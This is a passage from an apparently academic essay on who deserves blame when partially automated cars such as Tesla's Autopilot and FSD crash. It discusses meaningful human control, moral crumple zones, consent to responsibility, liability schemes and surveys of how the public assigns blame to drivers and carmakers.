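The cause of the lapse also matters. The woman forgot her dog partly because of how her own mind works, but attention fades in nearly everyone who supervises reliable software, so the daydreamer's lapse seems to come more from the task than from character. Sher could reply that a weakness people share is still part of each of them. The reply is consistent, but it makes people blameworthy for things they couldn't help, which is already the main objection to his account.

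### Meaningful human control

These theories are for judging a person after a crash. Meaningful human control is a test that designers can apply beforehand to the whole arrangement of people and machines. The idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into two conditions, which they also apply to cars: the system must respond to relevant human reasons, and its conduct must be traceable to a person able to answer for it.

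The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in a situation and to the facts that bear on them. One example of a failure is a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The Ford in San Antonio had a comparable weakness, because its cruise control responded to vehicles it had detected moving, while the driver needed it to respond to anything in the lane.

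The reasons that guide a car don't have to be the driver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car should always follow the traffic rules that public authorities set. The speeding Ford in Philadelphia was following its driver's wishes instead of the speed limit.

The other condition, called the tracing condition, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly blame them for its effects. Despite its name, the condition isn't about earlier choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but don't feel responsible for how soldiers use it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap. Level 2 cars can easily produce the same split between engineers who know the software's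 weak points and drivers who know that they are responsible.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues present a way to score this condition. Each person gets a score on a six-point scale for four things: operating the car, being involved, understanding the system, and understanding their own responsibility. The result is the lowest of the four top scores, where each top score is the highest that anyone achieves on that item. The example below uses invented scores.

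| | Operating the car | Involvement | Understanding the system | Understanding their responsibility | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Engineer | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Highest | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | **5** |

The system scores 5 out of 6, although neither the engineer nor the driver scores above 2 on everything. The method combines the engineer's knowledge with the driver's sense of responsibility, as if one person had both, so it would miss the gap that the 2018 paper describes. Scoring each person separately and taking the best individual result would give 2, which better reflects the original condition. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call their table a compressed version that users can refine, and this change would be a good first refinement.

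Philosophers and engineers have also applied the idea to real crashes. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* reviewed recent accidents and found that people's responsibility did not match their ability to fulfil it. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, similarly conclude that a driver's formal responsibility may be psychologically or physically unreasonable in practice.

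### How the nearest person absorbs the blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. A culpability gap means that nobody deserves blame, which may be true of the watcher's crash. A moral accountability gap means that the people involved can't explain what happened. A public accountability gap arises when officials can't explain their decisions to citizens, for example if they approve a car using data that only its maker understands. An active responsibility gap exists before any crash, when people don't know their duties or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. The daydreamer's difficulty is an active responsibility gap, and punishing them afterwards would do little to fix it.

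A culpability gap may go unnoticed because people blame someone anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. The term compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

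Elish's main examples come from outside driving. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. News reports concentrated on the pilots' errors. Elish writes that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any remaining failure must be the pilot's. Level 2 drivers are held to a stricter standard, because they must be ready to take over with no notice.

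The public sometimes blames the manufacturer rather than the operator, as it did in the 1980s when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. Elish points out that the operators could not see the fault, and that the story became public only after months of investigation. By contrast, a car crash usually becomes public at once, the driver has a brake pedal, and the software's part may take months to establish. After the Fairfield crash, the highway patrol reminded drivers of their responsibility before anyone had confirmed that the software was on.

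Elish warns about where blame tends to fall, but her argument doesn't show that a particular driver is innocent. She applies it to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking. But the safety driver was looking down and may have been watching a video. If she was, her lack of control was partly her own doing. Investigators can also avoid the pattern Elish describes, as the NTSB did when it listed the cars' design as a contributing factor in both Ford crashes.

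### The four drivers compared

The table applies each account to the original example, in which an attentive person driving by hand would just have avoided the stopped car.

| Account | Watcher | Daydreamer | Phone reader | Sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control and knowledge at the time of the crash | Largely excused: didn't know the car wouldn't brake | Largely excused | To blame | Excused |
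| Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's real chance to intervene | Excused if most people would brake as late | Excused if most people would drift | To blame | To blame if they could have pulled over |
| Tracing | Excused if switching it on was reasonable | To blame only for ignoring signs of fading attention | To blame without it | To blame if they felt sleepy |
| Sher's negligence | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | To blame | To blame if they missed clear signs of sleepiness |
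| Meaningful human control | Overestimates the software | Can't sustain the task | Can do the task but neglects it | Can do the task until too sleepy |
| Elish's crumple zone | Likely to absorb blame unfairly | Likely to absorb blame unfairly | Deserves blame, but it may hide faults in the design | Deserves blame if they felt sleepy, but it may hide faults in the design |

Every account allows some blame for the phone reader, who could have put the phone down at any moment. None supports much blame for the watcher, unless drivers have a legal duty to distrust software that has almost always worked. The accounts differ about the sleeper only when applied to the crash alone. Nearly all of them give the same verdict when applied to the minutes before it as well.

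Theories of blame disagree most about the driver who daydreams while the software drives. If blame requires a choice, this driver deserves little unless they noticed their mind wandering and let it continue. They may deserve a good deal if falling below a standard is enough, but then the standard itself has to be fair. The evidence favours leniency, because most people's attention would fade in the same position.

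### What follows for companies

Excusing the driver doesn't automatically make the company blameworthy, because the company must also meet the conditions for blame. So many people contribute to its decisions that perhaps no single engineer did anything wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

But a carmaker is usually better placed than a driver to meet those conditions. It decides over months or years, with engineers and data, how much its system will depend on human attention. A driver can't know that they will miss a particular stopped car on a particular evening, but a company with hundreds of thousands of cars on the road can be fairly sure that some of its customers will miss one. That makes tracing more convincing against the company than against the daydreamer, provided that the company could have reduced the risk at reasonable cost. Ford, for example, could have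 told drivers about the 65 mph limit and built a monitor that added up short glances.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say designers should find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part before relying on them, and change the system, the training or the roads if they aren't. Training may not be enough. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a discussion in which a group of 11 Dutch driving examiners said that nobody takes responsibility for making sure drivers understand these systems, and urged designers not to make monitoring a key part of the driver's job at all. Calvert and colleagues attribute aviation's safety record partly to gradual automation, developed with pilots, and to systematic reporting of incidents.

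If a company took all these precautions and a watcher still braked too late, the company would have a good defence, and perhaps nobody would deserve blame for the crash. Somebody would still have to pay for the damage, and the company could argue that the driver had agreed before setting off to take responsibility.

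## Whether a driver can become responsible by agreeing to it

Tesla and Ford both tell owners that the driver stays responsible while the software is on. A driver who knows this and switches it on anyway seems to have accepted those terms. If acceptance were enough, the driver would be responsible even for a crash they couldn't have prevented because their attention had faded, since they would have agreed to take the blame either way. Philosophers first developed this argument about weapons.

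### The blank check

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) replies to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that armies should not use robots that choose their own goals. Sparrow reasoned that if such a robot shot surrendering soldiers, blaming a programmer or commander would be unfair, because neither controlled its choice. Punishing the robot would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Yet the ethics of war requires someone to answer for the act.

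Champagne and Tonkens accept all of this but think Sparrow missed an option. People can connect two things just by agreeing to, as they do when they let the word "chair" stand for chairs. In the same way, a senior commander who knows that the robots are unpredictable can freely agree in advance to take the blame and punishment for whatever they do, in exchange for the prestige of high office. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility, because the agreement settles who will be responsible but not how much they will have to answer for. They admit that it works like scapegoating, but argue that consent makes it fair. They add that if nobody will agree to it, the army should not use the robots.

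A ship's captain is the best precedent for the idea that drivers can become responsible for what a car's software does by agreeing to be. The captain accepts blame for the officers' conduct as part of the job, even when nothing the captain did led to it.

A driver who switches on supervised automation could be said to accept responsibility in advance, as a commander does for military robots, though the driver's responsibility is smaller. But Champagne and Tonkens expect the commander's agreement to make the robots safer, because someone who faces punishment for the robots' crimes will work hard to prevent them. A Tesla owner has no such influence over the software and can limit the risk only by watching the road or driving by hand.

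### Why agreeing to be blamed is not enough

In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) objects that blame implies fault. If the commander was careless in using the robots, they deserve blame for that, with or without the agreement. If they took every reasonable care, they are not at fault, and the agreement can't change that. He points out that declaring yourself worthy of hatred doesn't make it fitting for others to hate you. He extends the argument to criminal punishment, because a conviction condemns the offender as well as imposing a penalty.

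Champagne and Tonkens answer a different objection, that the commander didn't cause the killing, by arguing that responsibility can exist without a causal link. But that doesn't show that it can exist without fault, at least if responsibility includes blame. A navy may dismiss a captain over an officer's crime, under a rule the captain agreed to, even if no one thinks the captain did wrong. Similarly, a driver might give up the right to complain about a false accusation of negligence, but that wouldn't make the accusation true.

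Kiener also considers strict liability, which makes people liable without fault. Criminal law mostly reserves it for minor offences that carry little stigma, and usually places the burden on those who benefit most from a dangerous activity. A commander's liability for a robot's war crimes fits neither description. Letting commanders refuse liability would make the burden fairer, but the freer they are to refuse, the less reliably their agreement closes the responsibility gap.

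That second objection is weaker when applied to drivers. They benefit from the software themselves, and they can choose to drive by hand on any trip, so that the software can't cause a crash for which nobody is responsible. But a conviction for killing someone carries a heavy stigma, and Kiener's point about fault applies to drivers as much as to commanders.

### Agreeing to answer for a crash

Kiener thinks people can instead agree, before or after the harm, to be answerable for it. This means taking on an obligation to explain what happened, which may bring further obligations to apologise, ask after the injured and take precautions against it happening again.

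Kiener's main argument compares making oneself answerable with making a promise. According to the philosopher David Owens, promises bind people because it is good for us to have authority over what others owe us. If a friend has promised to help you move house, you can hold them to it or release them. Kiener argues that injured people have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, because they can then demand it or let it go, whereas they have no say over an explanation given only as a favour. He concludes that people must be able to make themselves answerable, just as they can make promises.

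One might object that an injured cyclist's needs already oblige anyone who can explain the crash to do so. Kiener replies that wanting someone to have an obligation doesn't create one; otherwise, his neighbour could oblige him to paint the neighbour's house just by wanting it enough. Even where a duty already exists, accepting it makes it more definite and gives the victim a particular person to turn to.

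On Kiener's account, only people involved in developing or using the AI can take on this responsibility. Their acceptance is worth more the closer they were to the harm and the more they contributed to it. An apology from the driver means something because they were there, but the company's engineers can better explain why the car swerved. A driver's acceptance therefore gives the company no reason to stay silent. Kiener has since argued in *AI and Responsibility* (2025) that harm caused by AI involves an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

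### Taking responsibility after the fact

Some drivers voluntarily accept responsibility after a crash. Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, imagines two truck drivers who have both put off having their brakes checked. One hits and kills a child, while the other gets home safely. Wolf thinks they deserve equal blame because they were equally careless. Yet she would be appalled if the first driver told himself that thousands of people neglect their brakes and carried on as before. She thinks he should feel worse than the other driver and want to do something for the family, and that his friends should remind him how much of what happened was bad luck. Wolf calls this willingness to take responsibility for the effects of one's actions a virtue without a name. People also show it when they offer to pay for a vase they broke, even if they may not have been at fault.

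Enoch (2011), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, argues that people can make themselves responsible for some things they didn't control. Nobody alive can do this for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, which is too remote from anything they do. People are already responsible for their own actions, whether or not they accept it. The actions of their young children and the uncontrolled consequences of their choices fall between these two cases. Enoch argues that people can choose to become responsible for these, and sometimes have a duty to.

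A driver who was watching the road when the car swerved into a cyclist belongs in this middle area. On both Wolf's view and Enoch's, the driver may be wrong to dismiss the injury as Tesla's problem. But Wolf says explicitly that blame depends only on fault, and Enoch presents his view as compatible with denying that luck affects what people deserve.

The clearest recent example of a driver accepting responsibility is Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers football team. On July 14, 2026, he was travelling at 20 mph in Palo Alto, California, with his Tesla's Autopilot on, when his phone slid off his lap and between the seats. He looked down for it, and within seconds the car veered into oncoming traffic and hit a Mercedes, according to DeMattia in *'It's Always Your Fault'*. Shanahan broke his nose, his hand and three ribs. The other driver, a 21-year-old woman, was unhurt.

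Early reports blamed her for an unsafe turn, and Shanahan corrected them. He had used Autopilot for nine years and didn't know whether it had malfunctioned or he had accidentally turned it off while reaching for the phone. Either way, he told reporters, "it is always your fault, whether you're on autopilot or not".

He was right about his own crash, because he had looked away to find a phone. He acknowledged a fault that already existed and cleared someone who had done nothing wrong. But "always" is too strong, since it would also blame a driver who was watching the road and had half a second to react.

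A driver who readily accepts all the blame can also make it harder to find out what happened. Voyiakis (2020), in *Moral Luck, Responsibility, and Systems of Tort Liability*, raises this problem for Wolf. Her truck driver's remorse might satisfy everyone and so end the search for the true cause. If Shanahan's software did malfunction, other owners need to know. Voyiakis also suggests that a driver who shrugs off a death appals us for a simpler reason: he has cleared himself before anyone has examined the facts.

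### Paying without being to blame

*Moral entanglement* (Goetze, 2021) distinguishes accepting fault from taking on obligations and from fulfilling them. Compensation doesn't require anyone to accept fault. Under German law, for example, a vehicle's owner is liable for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless, while the driver is liable only if at fault. The owner must carry insurance that covers both.

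Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin defend a similar arrangement for automated cars whose users have no duty to intervene. They argue that users can fairly bear the cost of crashes because users knowingly take part in an activity that puts others at risk. But they reject making each user pay for their own car's crashes, because the user whose car crashes did nothing different from the others and was unlucky. They propose that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, based partly on how far each person drives.

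Suppose a million people each travel 10,000 miles a year in such cars, and the software causes 100 crashes costing $200,000 each. If users paid individually, 100 of them would owe $200,000 each and the rest nothing. A shared scheme would charge everyone $20 a year, or a fifth of a cent per mile.

The same reasoning would apply to supervised cars when an attentive driver could not have prevented the crash. It doesn't excuse a driver who was reading messages, because that driver acted differently from careful users and could fairly pay more.

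A driver's agreement to pay is worth little to the victim if the driver can't afford it. US states generally require far less insurance cover than a serious injury costs, according to a chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*, a 2015 collection on automated driving. And if users pay for the software's errors, the carmaker has less reason to fix them. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore want manufacturers to keep some liability, but not so much that they stop developing cars that would save lives.

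Economists disagree about which rule would make the roads safest. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) models roads on which every car is autonomous. Shavell found that strict liability for manufacturers would tend to leave the risk of accidents about the same as having no liability would. He proposes strict liability with damages paid to the state, so victims would have to rely on other insurance. The model has no human drivers, so it can't show who should pay when a supervising driver misses an error.

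New Zealand goes further and compensates injured people from public insurance instead of making individuals liable. Voyiakis thinks a good scheme of this kind can make it unnecessary for people to take personal responsibility for accidents, much as a good safety feature makes some driving skills unnecessary. That seems right about money, but a fund can't apologise on the driver's behalf. The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested asking whether a driver who had run over a child would feel at ease on learning that insurance had already paid, and surely many drivers wouldn't.

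### The case for holding drivers to the terms

Tesla's terms require drivers to keep their attention on the road, be able to intervene at once and bear responsibility for driving safely, according to Dünya's *Tesla Avrupa'da geri adım attı*. Carmakers can defend such terms by pointing out that adults accept comparable risks whenever they drive. A tyre can burst or a child can run into the road, and few motorists could explain how their brakes work, yet people still regard them as having accepted the risks of driving. If supervised automation is safer than driving by hand, its users accept a smaller risk than other motorists do.

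This is a good argument for making drivers insure themselves and answer for what happens, but it doesn't support blaming them when they aren't at fault. A motorist whose tyre bursts despite proper maintenance may have to pay for the damage, but nobody calls them negligent for accepting the risk. If the comparison with ordinary driving is fair, drivers who supervise software deserve the same protection from blame.

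Even an agreement to pay for harm and answer for it counts only if the driver understands the system's limits, has a fair choice and can do what they promise. The agreement also cannot take anything away from people who did not agree to it.

### What owners are told

A driver can accept the general risk of errors without knowing every cause. But Ford's manual left out the 65 mph limit on braking for stopped cars, which made it harder for customers to judge how much depended on them.

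Product names can also mislead. On October 6, 2026, Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" somewhat misleading. Two days later, Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, according to Tesla Mag's *Le FSD devient « Tesla Conduite Assistée » en Europe* (2026). The system's functions did not change, and Tesla kept the old name in the United States. UA.News' *Tesla renames Full Self-Driving in Europe after German objections* reported that Tesla still promised on its German page to take drivers "almost anywhere" with minimal intervention, though the page also mentioned active supervision.

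The name change came out of Tesla's talks with the ministry, which now supports approving the system across Europe. The transport minister, Steffen Bilger, said that drivers would remain "100 percent" responsible for driving safely, according to dpa-AFX's *Tesla benennt nach Kritik Assistenzsystem in Europa um*. Drivers took no part in those talks. Their legal duty doesn't depend on their consent, so it isn't evidence that they agreed to anything.

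The old name is only weak evidence about what a particular driver believed. "Supervised" has been part of the name for some time, and anyone who uses the software soon learns that they are supposed to watch the road. Accurate information also doesn't guarantee that a driver will act on it. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, some trained drivers still hit the obstacle.

### Who has a fair choice

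Most owners can leave the software off, so they choose much more freely than someone who must accept the terms to keep a job. But some paid Tesla up to $15,000 for a package that it said would eventually drive the car by itself, according to Monitor's *Tesla spremenila definicijo popolnoma samostojne vožnje*. Tesla later admitted that cars built between 2016 and 2023 lacked the necessary hardware. By September 2025, it had redefined the package so that software needing constant supervision could qualify. These buyers can still decline to use the software on any given trip, but paying for a car that was supposed to drive itself is hardly the same as volunteering to supervise one.

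The choice is harder for people who can no longer drive safely by hand. In July 2026, Tesla posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old from San Diego who uses FSD to visit her family and run errands. In the video, she says, "I don't have to wait for someone." When Tesla posted an earlier video of an 87-year-old woman trying out a Cybertruck, it wrote that the software "can give you back your freedom".

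Tesla also cautions that none of its features can replace an attentive driver. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes two personal injury lawyers who object to the advertising. One, Brian White, said that people who rely on the software because of slow reactions, poor sight or memory problems are "a poor backup" for it. His argument is sound, though such lawyers have an interest in suing carmakers. The article also cites University of Iowa research in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes involving right turns.

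None of this shows that Lois is an unsafe driver. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on how quickly people take over, though people in their nineties are surely rare in simulator studies. An older person may be safer with the software than without it, as Musk maintains. But many older people who can no longer drive safely by hand may have to choose between using the software and giving up their independence. Those who accept the duty to supervise it in order to stay independent may be promising something they can't do, and the advertising encourages them to promise it.

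### People who never agreed

If a driver agrees with Tesla to bear all the responsibility, a cyclist injured by the car gains another person to claim against. But the cyclist didn't sign the agreement, so it shouldn't take away any claim they already have against the company. Otherwise a company could shift the cost of its mistakes onto customers who can't pay, and so onto the people those customers injure.

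Other road users also bear a physical risk they didn't choose. The philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out that if automated cars cut annual US road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that each person's risk before any accident is what matters. A glued-in windshield may occasionally delay a rescue, but fitting one is still in everyone's interest because it makes each person safer on average.

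They add that this defence fails if the technology raises the risk for an identifiable group. The two fatal Ford crashes and the Fairfield crash all involved vehicles that had stopped on a highway. If supervised cars hit stopped vehicles more often than other cars do, police officers and motorists who break down are such a group, and a driver's agreement can't justify the extra danger to them. Three crashes are too few to show this, especially as nobody has confirmed that the software was on in Fairfield, so regulators would need to compare the rates.

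### Promising to stay alert

By accepting the owner terms, drivers also promise something that people may be unable to do. Someone who promises to stay awake for four days will fail, even if they are sincere. They may deserve blame for making the promise if they knew it was impossible, but not for falling asleep on the third night. A promise to watch reliable software for an hour and notice every error is less extreme, but the research on attention suggests many people would break it without meaning to.

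A carmaker could reply that the promise is a guarantee. A builder who guarantees that a roof won't leak must repair it if it leaks in a freak storm, even if the work was perfect. Drivers could similarly guarantee that they will pay if the car hits someone. Such a guarantee makes sense, but it would only make drivers owe compensation. A crash alone wouldn't prove that they were careless, just as a leak doesn't prove that the builder did bad work.

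Drivers can sincerely promise to do things within their control, such as putting the phone away, taking breaks and leaving the software off when they are tired. Drivers who break that promise give others good reason to blame them. A driver who kept the promise but still failed to notice a stopped car and hit it would owe the victims compensation and an honest account of what happened, but wouldn't deserve blame for the crash.

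## How the public and drivers themselves assign responsibility

Drivers who do their best to supervise the software may not deserve blame for missing an error, but other people are likely to blame them anyway. Beckers and colleagues tested this with 250 licensed drivers recruited online. Each read a story about Robyn, whose partially automated car had driven well for a long time. The car then reached a situation it couldn't handle and signaled Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

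The story had five versions. In one, Robyn was paying full attention to the car and the road. In the others, Robyn was looking for a podcast, reading news on the car's screen, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated how aware Robyn would be of the situation and whether Robyn could take control successfully. Then they rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were, from 0 to 100. The three ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so participants could rate the manufacturer as more responsible without rating Robyn as less responsible.

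Participants held Robyn mainly responsible in every version. The researchers' statistical model excluded 12 people who had failed attention checks. In that model, the manufacturer's responsibility rating was about 56 points below Robyn's, and the car's was about 65 points below Robyn's. Participants held Robyn more responsible when Robyn was distracted than when attentive, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

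Participants recognised that a distracted Robyn would be less aware and so less able to take over. But those who thought Robyn less able to take over did not hold Robyn less responsible or the company more responsible. It also made no significant difference whether Robyn had chosen to look at a screen or had drifted into a daydream. Beckers and colleagues call this mismatch a culpability gap, in which people blame drivers beyond what they think the drivers could have prevented.

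Many participants gave reasons much like the philosophers' arguments about earlier choices and consent. They said Robyn should have expected the software to fail, had chosen to use it, and had a manual that explained the driver's duty. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react held Robyn less responsible.

### Whether responsibility should match ability

Beckers and colleagues judge these ratings by Flemisch and colleagues' norm that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome. If Robyn's ability to take over is rated 30 out of 100, Robyn's responsibility should be rated 30 at most. The researchers offer this as a rough illustration, since 30 on one scale may not mean the same as 30 on the other.

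Anyone who traces blame back to an earlier choice will reject the norm in its simple form. Under that norm, a driver who reads the news for several minutes would deserve less blame than one who glances at a list of podcasts, because the reader is less able to take over. A sleeping driver would deserve almost none. The norm is more convincing when supervising the software itself reduces the driver's ability, as when a driver's mind wanders on a monotonous road. Even then, someone who accepts Sher's account of negligence could say that Robyn fell below the standard of care.

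The daydreaming versions are the best evidence that the public is too harsh, because most theories of blame treat daydreaming more leniently than reading. But participants gave similar reasons in both cases, and Beckers and colleagues aren't sure whether the participants considered the difference. Some of them may also think that drivers can stop themselves daydreaming.

The wording of the question may have widened the gap too. Participants rated how "responsible" each party was, a word the researchers deliberately left open to legal, causal and moral readings. Someone who gave Robyn 90 may have meant only that supervising the car was Robyn's job. The attentive version has a different weakness. It doesn't explain why Robyn failed to take over, so participants could have assumed that Robyn was slow or incompetent.

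The participants were also young, with a median age of 25, and 201 of the 250 rarely or never drove a partially automated car. They had no information about how supervising the software affects a driver's attention. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether such information, or more experience with the cars, would change people's judgements.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Robyn's car signalled for help, but Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied a crash closer to a silent failure. The software stays on course towards a pedestrian when it should swerve, the supervising human doesn't intervene, and the pedestrian dies. In other versions, a human drives and the software is supposed to step in. The table shows how much more people blamed the human than the car or its maker when both had erred.

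| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions, including cars with two human or two software drivers | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

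The effect runs in the same direction in all five experiments, but its size varies greatly. The last two used the same kind of article, so the fall from 10.7 to 2.6 points probably comes from differences in who took part. In the representative sample, the car or its maker still received about 66 points out of 100.

This gap is much smaller than the 56 points in Robyn's case. One likely reason is that Awad and Levine's software plainly makes a mistake, while Robyn's car detects that it has reached its limits and hands control back to the driver, as its maker said it might. If so, the public may be much more willing to blame the company when software fails without warning than Beckers and colleagues' figures suggest.

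When the main driver was steering safely and the other driver swerved into a pedestrian, people blamed the one that swerved, whether human or machine. So people don't simply go easy on machines. Awad, Levine and colleagues' *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the research, also found that participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the software don't explain the difference.

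People seem to blame the car or its maker less when a human is there to share the blame. In the second experiment, they gave the car or its maker about 76 points when the car was fully automated but only 60 when a human was supervising, although the software made the same fatal mistake in both cases. This fits Elish's warning that the nearest person absorbs the blame.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied humans and machines that acted independently, with neither supervising the other. Their three experiments, with 628 people in total, used stories about driving, medicine and the military. In the first two, participants blamed a party that had broken a norm more than one that hadn't, whether it was human or machine. The extra blame may therefore come from the supervising role, but the stories differ in too many other ways to be sure.

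### When blame moves to the company

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes, however difficult the situation was. Li and colleagues (2016) found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash caused by an autonomous car than for one caused by a human driver.

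How much responsibility people assign to the person in the car depends heavily on whether that person can override it. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its maker when the occupant had no steering wheel, pedals or switch to intervene with. A 2020 study by Pöllänen and colleagues found that people held a driver who could override the automation about as responsible as one driving by hand. The public therefore seems to give the ability to intervene much the same importance as carmakers do.

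However, people sometimes hold occupants responsible even when they can't control the car. Zhai reports in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that people in China and South Korea held users of fully automated cars responsible for crashes. They expected users to foresee what using such a car might lead to, though they didn't think the users had more control.

Professional duty may have a similar effect. For *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about ambulances that would drive without the crew touching the controls. Asked who would be most responsible for a crash, 21 chose the crew on board and only eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer. For emergency runs, the numbers were 19 and nine. Most of the staff therefore held their own profession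 responsible. However, the sample is tiny, and the questions didn't describe a particular crash, so the staff may have imagined one that the crew could have prevented.

People judging real crashes also consider what companies promised. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi describe a 2025 analysis by Sun, Chen and Zhang of social media comments, in which people blamed the driving systems, the human drivers and the publicity for the vehicles. The invented stories generally leave out advertising, though it could shift blame towards a company that oversold its software.

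These findings bear on which laws people will accept. A rule that protects the occupant of a car with no controls fits most people's intuitions, but one that protects someone sitting behind a working steering wheel may look like an excuse for carelessness, even if the software was doing all the driving. Holding that person liable, however, may discourage people from using automated driving. One of the Himeji staff wrote that they wouldn't use it if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while it was on.

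### How responsible drivers feel

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked drivers how responsible they felt while supervising software that kept failing. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and recruited at Delft University of Technology, sat in a simulator wearing virtual reality headsets. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. On every automated run it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

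Each driver tried two ways of sharing the steering, four times each. With haptic shared control, the driver and the software apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver can feel how the software is steering and keep correcting it. With traded control, the software steers until the driver turns the wheel hard enough to take over completely. The software gradually resumes steering once the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

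After each run, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how responsible they had felt for the driving task and whether they had felt sufficient control. They felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference. They felt more in control when they shared the steering, though the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory. Drivers also reacted faster to the failures in that mode.

George and colleagues suggest that telling drivers about their responsibility beforehand was enough to make them accept it. That is plausible, but every driver received the same instructions, so there was no uninformed group to compare them with. Drivers also had little chance to become complacent, because the instructions warned that the software might cause collisions and each run lasted under two minutes. One driver reported feeling less responsible on a monotonous straight road, and another linked their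 sense of responsibility to not yet trusting the system. If others react the same way, months of smooth driving could weaken an owner's attention and sense of responsibility.

Feeling in control was also a poor guide to performance. Drivers who reacted later to the failures tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, possibly because a late reaction requires a larger correction, which feels more like taking charge. If a driver said after a crash that they had felt fully in control, that would therefore be weak evidence that they could have prevented it.

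Tesla owners have much longer experience with such software. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 interviews with users of Autopilot and FSD Beta, an early version of FSD, in the United States and Canada. Nineteen explicitly agreed that they had to stay in control and bear responsibility. One said they would "lose in court" if they blamed Autopilot. The researchers counted how many people raised each theme instead of polling everyone, so the other 80 didn't necessarily disagree.

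Accepting responsibility didn't keep owners attentive. One admitted to no longer paying full attention on familiar roads, and others rested a hand on the wheel or jiggled it mainly to satisfy the sensor. Owners trusted Autopilot on highways more than FSD Beta and were generally less watchful when using it. But some said the software made them more aware of traffic because they no longer had to concentrate on staying in lane. Suryana and colleagues concluded that neither system fully met the standard of meaningful human control.

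The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited owners through online Tesla groups and personal referrals, and relied on the owners' own accounts of how they drove. Tesla had also chosen the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, so they may have been unusually careful. FSD has improved a great deal since the beta, and its users may now relax as Autopilot users did then.

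### From invented crashes to real juries

Public opinion matters in American civil trials because jurors often decide how much blame a driver gets, though a majority's opinion can't settle whether the driver deserves it. Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with carmakers when the driver and the car have both made mistakes, leaving companies with too little pressure to improve their designs. They cite the period before the 1960s, when US carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people in their cars because courts attributed crashes to drivers' mistakes. Legislation was needed to establish that a car should be designed to protect its occupants in a crash, and Awad and Levine suggest that national safety rules may be needed again.

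There may be good reasons for such rules, but the experiments only weakly support the prediction about juries. The sample most like a jury pool, the 2,000 Americans, showed the smallest gap. Jurors also hear days of evidence, including expert testimony, receive instructions from a judge and have to persuade one another. An expert might explain, for example, how drivers' attention fades when software does the driving, which few of Beckers and colleagues' participants considered.

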